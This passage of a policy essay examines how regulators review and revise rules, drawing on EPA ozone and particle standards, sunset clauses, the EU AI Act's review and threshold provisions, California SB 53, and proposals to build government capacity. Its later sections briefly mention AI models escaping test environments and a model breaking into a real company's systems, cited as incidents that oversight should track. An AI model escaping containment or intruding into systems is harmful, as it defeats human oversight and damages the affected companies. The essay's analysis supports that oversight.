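The 1971 limit, which covered ozone and related gases together, relied heavily on a study of asthma patients in Los Angeles. The EPA later re-examined that study and decided it showed harm only at higher levels. The agency proposed a limit of 0.10 parts per million in 1978, then settled on 0.12 in 1979 after oil companies and White House economists had pressed for a weaker standard. The loosening therefore reflected both the re-examined evidence and outside pressure. Industry and environmentalists both sued, and a court upheld the new limit in 1981. Later experiments found that volunteers who exercised for several hours in air with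 0.08 parts per million of ozone lost some lung function, and in 1997 the EPA adopted an eight-hour limit that was stricter overall.

The EPA tightened the standard 18 years after relaxing it, although the law called for a review every five years. The agency has often missed its deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. Another part of the Clean Air Act requires it to review its standards for hazardous pollutants every eight years. It issued one for paper mills in 1998 and did not publish the revised version until 2012.

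The reviews of particle limits worked better because Congress also paid for research. It gave the EPA more money than the agency had asked for, and the National Research Council helped plan a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. The EPA had started with a single limit on all airborne particles. As studies linked the smallest ones most strongly to illness, it changed the limit to cover only particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added one for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controls on particles account for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all American federal regulation. They argue that a scheduled review encourages research, since few people will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed.

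### The AI Act's review clause

The EU's AI Act contains a similar commitment. Its review clause, *Article 112*, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on wider questions by August 2028 and on the whole Act by August 2029.

The European Commission published the first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission had consulted national governments, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and sorted 3,791 reported incidents from a database compiled largely from news stories. About 30% of the incidents seemed relevant enough to examine closely. The Commission concluded that there was too little experience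 to judge most of the rules.

The review identified one likely gap: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. But negotiators had agreed to ban such systems 13 days earlier, without waiting for the review. The bans are in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whose preamble mentions the review clause.

Later reviews will have the same difficulty. The main high-risk duties now start in December 2027, so the report due in August 2028 can draw on at most eight months of experience. The Act gives the Commission a schedule for reviews and a right to request information from national authorities, but no research programme comparable to the one on particles. The Commission does hope to learn from supervised test schemes for AI firms.

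### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. ACUS's *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), a recommendation from the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, notes that this has the advantage of giving the public a chance to comment, when a rule expires, on whether the agency should keep or change it.

But renewal can become a habit. Congress's moratorium on banning saccharin was meant to last 18 months, but Congress kept extending it. Rules can also lapse by accident. In 2006 Congress authorised three years of security rules for sites that hold dangerous chemicals, then repeatedly extended them. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator's objection prevented a quick vote and the rules expired, although nobody had shown that the sites had become safer.

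An end date also gives firms a reason to wait. If a lawsuit delays a rule by two years, the firm avoids 40% of the life of a five-year rule, but only 10% of a 20-year rule. Spread over the rule's life, $10 million of equipment costs $2 million a year under a five-year rule and $500,000 a year under a 20-year rule. Bennear and Wiener warn that scheduled reviews can have a similar effect, because firms may resist complying in the hope that the next review will relax the rule. But opponents may accept a rule more readily if they know they can reopen it.

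If an AI rule mainly requires reports, a company would save less by waiting than a factory owner does, because reports need little equipment and cost money every year. An accidental lapse in an AI rule could do more harm than one in a factory rule, because it might come just as a more capable model appeared.

The AI Act puts a sunset clause on the Commission's powers to amend certain parts of the Act, but not on companies' duties. The powers last for five years from August 2024, then renew for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal avoids an accidental lapse, but it also means that nobody has to decide whether the Commission has used the powers well.

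### Thresholds a regulator can change

Legislators can also put a number in the law and let a regulator update it. Winter and Bullock illustrate the need with the $100 million training-cost threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold would have required another law. Earlier drafts had a definition that was easier to update, and legislators probably added the fixed amount to reassure startups.

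The AI Act is more flexible. Article 51 requires the Commission to raise or lower the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as more efficient training methods or hardware. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend to six.

The Commission has less freedom with the list of high-risk uses. It may add a use if it falls within one of eight listed areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection. The second condition resembles an anti-backsliding clause. Only new legislation can change the bans.

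California's SB 53 has a weaker mechanism. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the text. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to update three definitions:

- a "frontier model", now one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- a "frontier developer", a person or company that trains such a model
- a "large frontier developer", one with yearly revenue above $500 million.

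The department must favour definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can check. But it can only advise the legislature, which would have to pass a bill to adopt them. The first deadline is 15 months after Newsom signed the law. If training keeps becoming more efficient at the rate Carlsmith cites, a developer could by then match a model at the threshold with little more than a quarter of the computing power. The California Legislature anticipated this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation.

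The yearly review also covers only who must comply. The break-ins exposed the most serious gap in the definition of a critical safety incident, but the department has no duty to review that definition, so Newsom had to issue a separate executive order to have it examined.

### Principles first, details later

When a regulator doesn't yet know which precautions work, it can start with a general duty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that prescribes a particular test for dangerous abilities. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer what companies must do, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but are vaguer and cost more to enforce.

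Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, closely supervising how companies apply them, and writing more rules as knowledge improves. This assumes that developers know best how to make their models safer but lack enough reason to do so, and that regulators can judge a company's precautions better than they can design them. It also assumes that frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules may be better from the start if these assumptions are wrong.

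A rule that states only a principle can stay in place for decades if regulators never add the details. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took 55 years to propose replacing ALARA, the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable," with precautions that begin at particular doses.

The EU's high-risk duties ran into trouble much sooner because the technical standards meant to supply the details were late. Many of the companies affected were ordinary businesses with little experience of AI law, and they could not handle the uncertainty as easily as a frontier developer might. A law that leaves details to be settled later therefore needs a fallback, such as temporary guidance, in case they are late.

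SB 53 also starts with general duties. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard for how developers manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Within a year of the law taking effect, state agencies were recommending minimum standards. Schuett and colleagues proposed roughly this sequence, though the break-ins sped it up.

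### Duties that produce evidence

The blood tests required for patients on clozapine eventually provided the evidence for relaxing that requirement. A duty to report or test can likewise provide evidence for relaxing AI rules, with fairly little effort from companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, though some asked for changes and better protection of their secrets.

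A pile of reports cannot by itself show whether a rule works, because a regulator also needs a comparison. ACUS suggests several ways to build one in:

- Collect data before a rule starts as well as afterwards.
- Set a threshold, then compare firms just above it with firms just below.
- Let a firm that shows promising evidence try another method, on condition that the agency can study the results.
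- Let states adopt different versions of a rule.

These comparisons would suit hiring software, which thousands of employers use. They would be much weaker for frontier AI, because catastrophes are rare and there are too few developers to compare statistically. Regulators would have to study more frequent events, such as failed safety tests or escapes from test environments, as the FAA did with engine shutdowns.

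Companies also control most of what they report. Employees can provide a check, but Winter and Bullock point out that SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only staff whose job involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks. A bill in Congress would protect any AI worker who reported a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken.

Agencies have a reason to collect too little data. Bennear and Wiener note that a reporting duty adds to the official cost of a new rule, so officials may leave it out. Without its own data, a government depends on complaints. When EU legislators eased the AI Act's duty to ensure that staff understand AI, they cited the experience of "stakeholders" and data on the burden for small firms, but did not say how well the duty had worked.

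### Building capacity before imposing heavy rules

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* combines several of these devices into a strategy. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that governments will eventually need to oversee it, and that building the ability to do so takes years. They therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate well later.

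Winter and Bullock want governments to require reports and published safety plans, followed by outside audits. Governments would also protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts, pay for independent testing and help companies guard their models against theft. Congress would not override state laws until it had decided what should replace them. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on such measures, and argue that even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify this.

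That argument works only if the measures do little harm, since a small chance of a huge benefit could otherwise justify almost any policy. Winter and Bullock recognise the danger in one case, leaving out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them to punish opponents or entrench itself. They also concede that officials with new tools may regulate too eagerly, and rely on elected politicians to restrain them. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the essay, adds that companies might benefit too, because a competent government could respond with narrower rules if the public suddenly demanded regulation.

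A power to revise a rule may also go unused. No health secretary ever used the power to remove saccharin's warning label, and nothing required anyone to decide whether to remove it. After the break-ins of 2026, California, which already had a law in force, moved towards stricter rules, while the federal government imposed no duties. The two governments also differ in their politics, so this comparison is only suggestive.

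Radical Optionality partly meets the objection because it includes some duties from the start, and the reports would give a new agency's staff regular work. It does not settle when a government should adopt stricter rules. One of the tools Winter and Bullock mention could help, a conditional rule that takes effect once a particular event occurs. For example, a legislature could require outside supervision of all further tests of a model that had broken into a real company's systems. Officials would still have to judge whether the condition had been met, but they could not ignore the question.

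### The price of flexibility

A rule that officials can easily relax when the evidence changes is also easy to relax under pressure. Suppose a country has 100 rules, of which 20 are needless and 80 are useful. A demanding procedure removes half of the needless rules and 5% of the useful ones, or ten needless rules and four useful ones. An easier procedure removes 90% of the needless rules and 30% of the useful ones, or 18 needless rules and 24 useful ones. The easier procedure removes eight more needless rules, but also 20 more useful ones. It is better only if keeping a needless rule does more than two and a half times as much harm as losing a useful one.

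These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a revision procedure should be judged by how well it separates good reasons for change from bad ones, rather than by how easy it makes revision. The rule could, for instance, require an agency to publish its evidence before changing a threshold in either direction, and to explain what has changed since the last decision.

Who controls the agency also matters. A reader commenting on Bullock's article pointed out that on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can freely dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which oversees much of the technology industry. If Congress let such a body adjust AI thresholds, the thresholds could change with each election, as the drilling rule did.

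### Separating reviewers from rule-makers

People who wrote a rule have a reputation to protect when they review it. In all five of McCray and colleagues' examples, one group assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, used to belong to the same department as the FAA. In 1974, after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners had failed in flight, critics accused the FAA, the manufacturer and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent the next year. The board still cannot change a rule, but regulators and other authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport.

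In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, proposed a similar division within the FDA. The agency would review every new drug after five years on the market, and the office that had approved the drug would share the decision with a separate safety office. The institute also wanted a public-private body to find money for the necessary studies, so that manufacturers might help pay for them.

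Separation gives less protection if politicians can replace the reviewers. In 2018 the EPA disbanded the expert panel that was helping its outside committee review the particle limits. The Biden administration dismissed the whole committee in 2021, and the second Trump administration did the same in January 2025. Fixed terms that span changes of government would help if nobody could end them early.

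The AI laws only partly separate the job of reviewing the rules from the jobs of writing and enforcing them. In California, the department that reviews SB 53's definitions neither wrote the law nor enforces it. In Europe, the Commission proposed the AI Act, enforces its rules for general-purpose models and conducts the reviews. It must take account of the views of Parliament, national governments and other bodies, but its own AI Office designs the method for judging risks. By August 2028 the Commission must also evaluate whether that office works well and has enough power.
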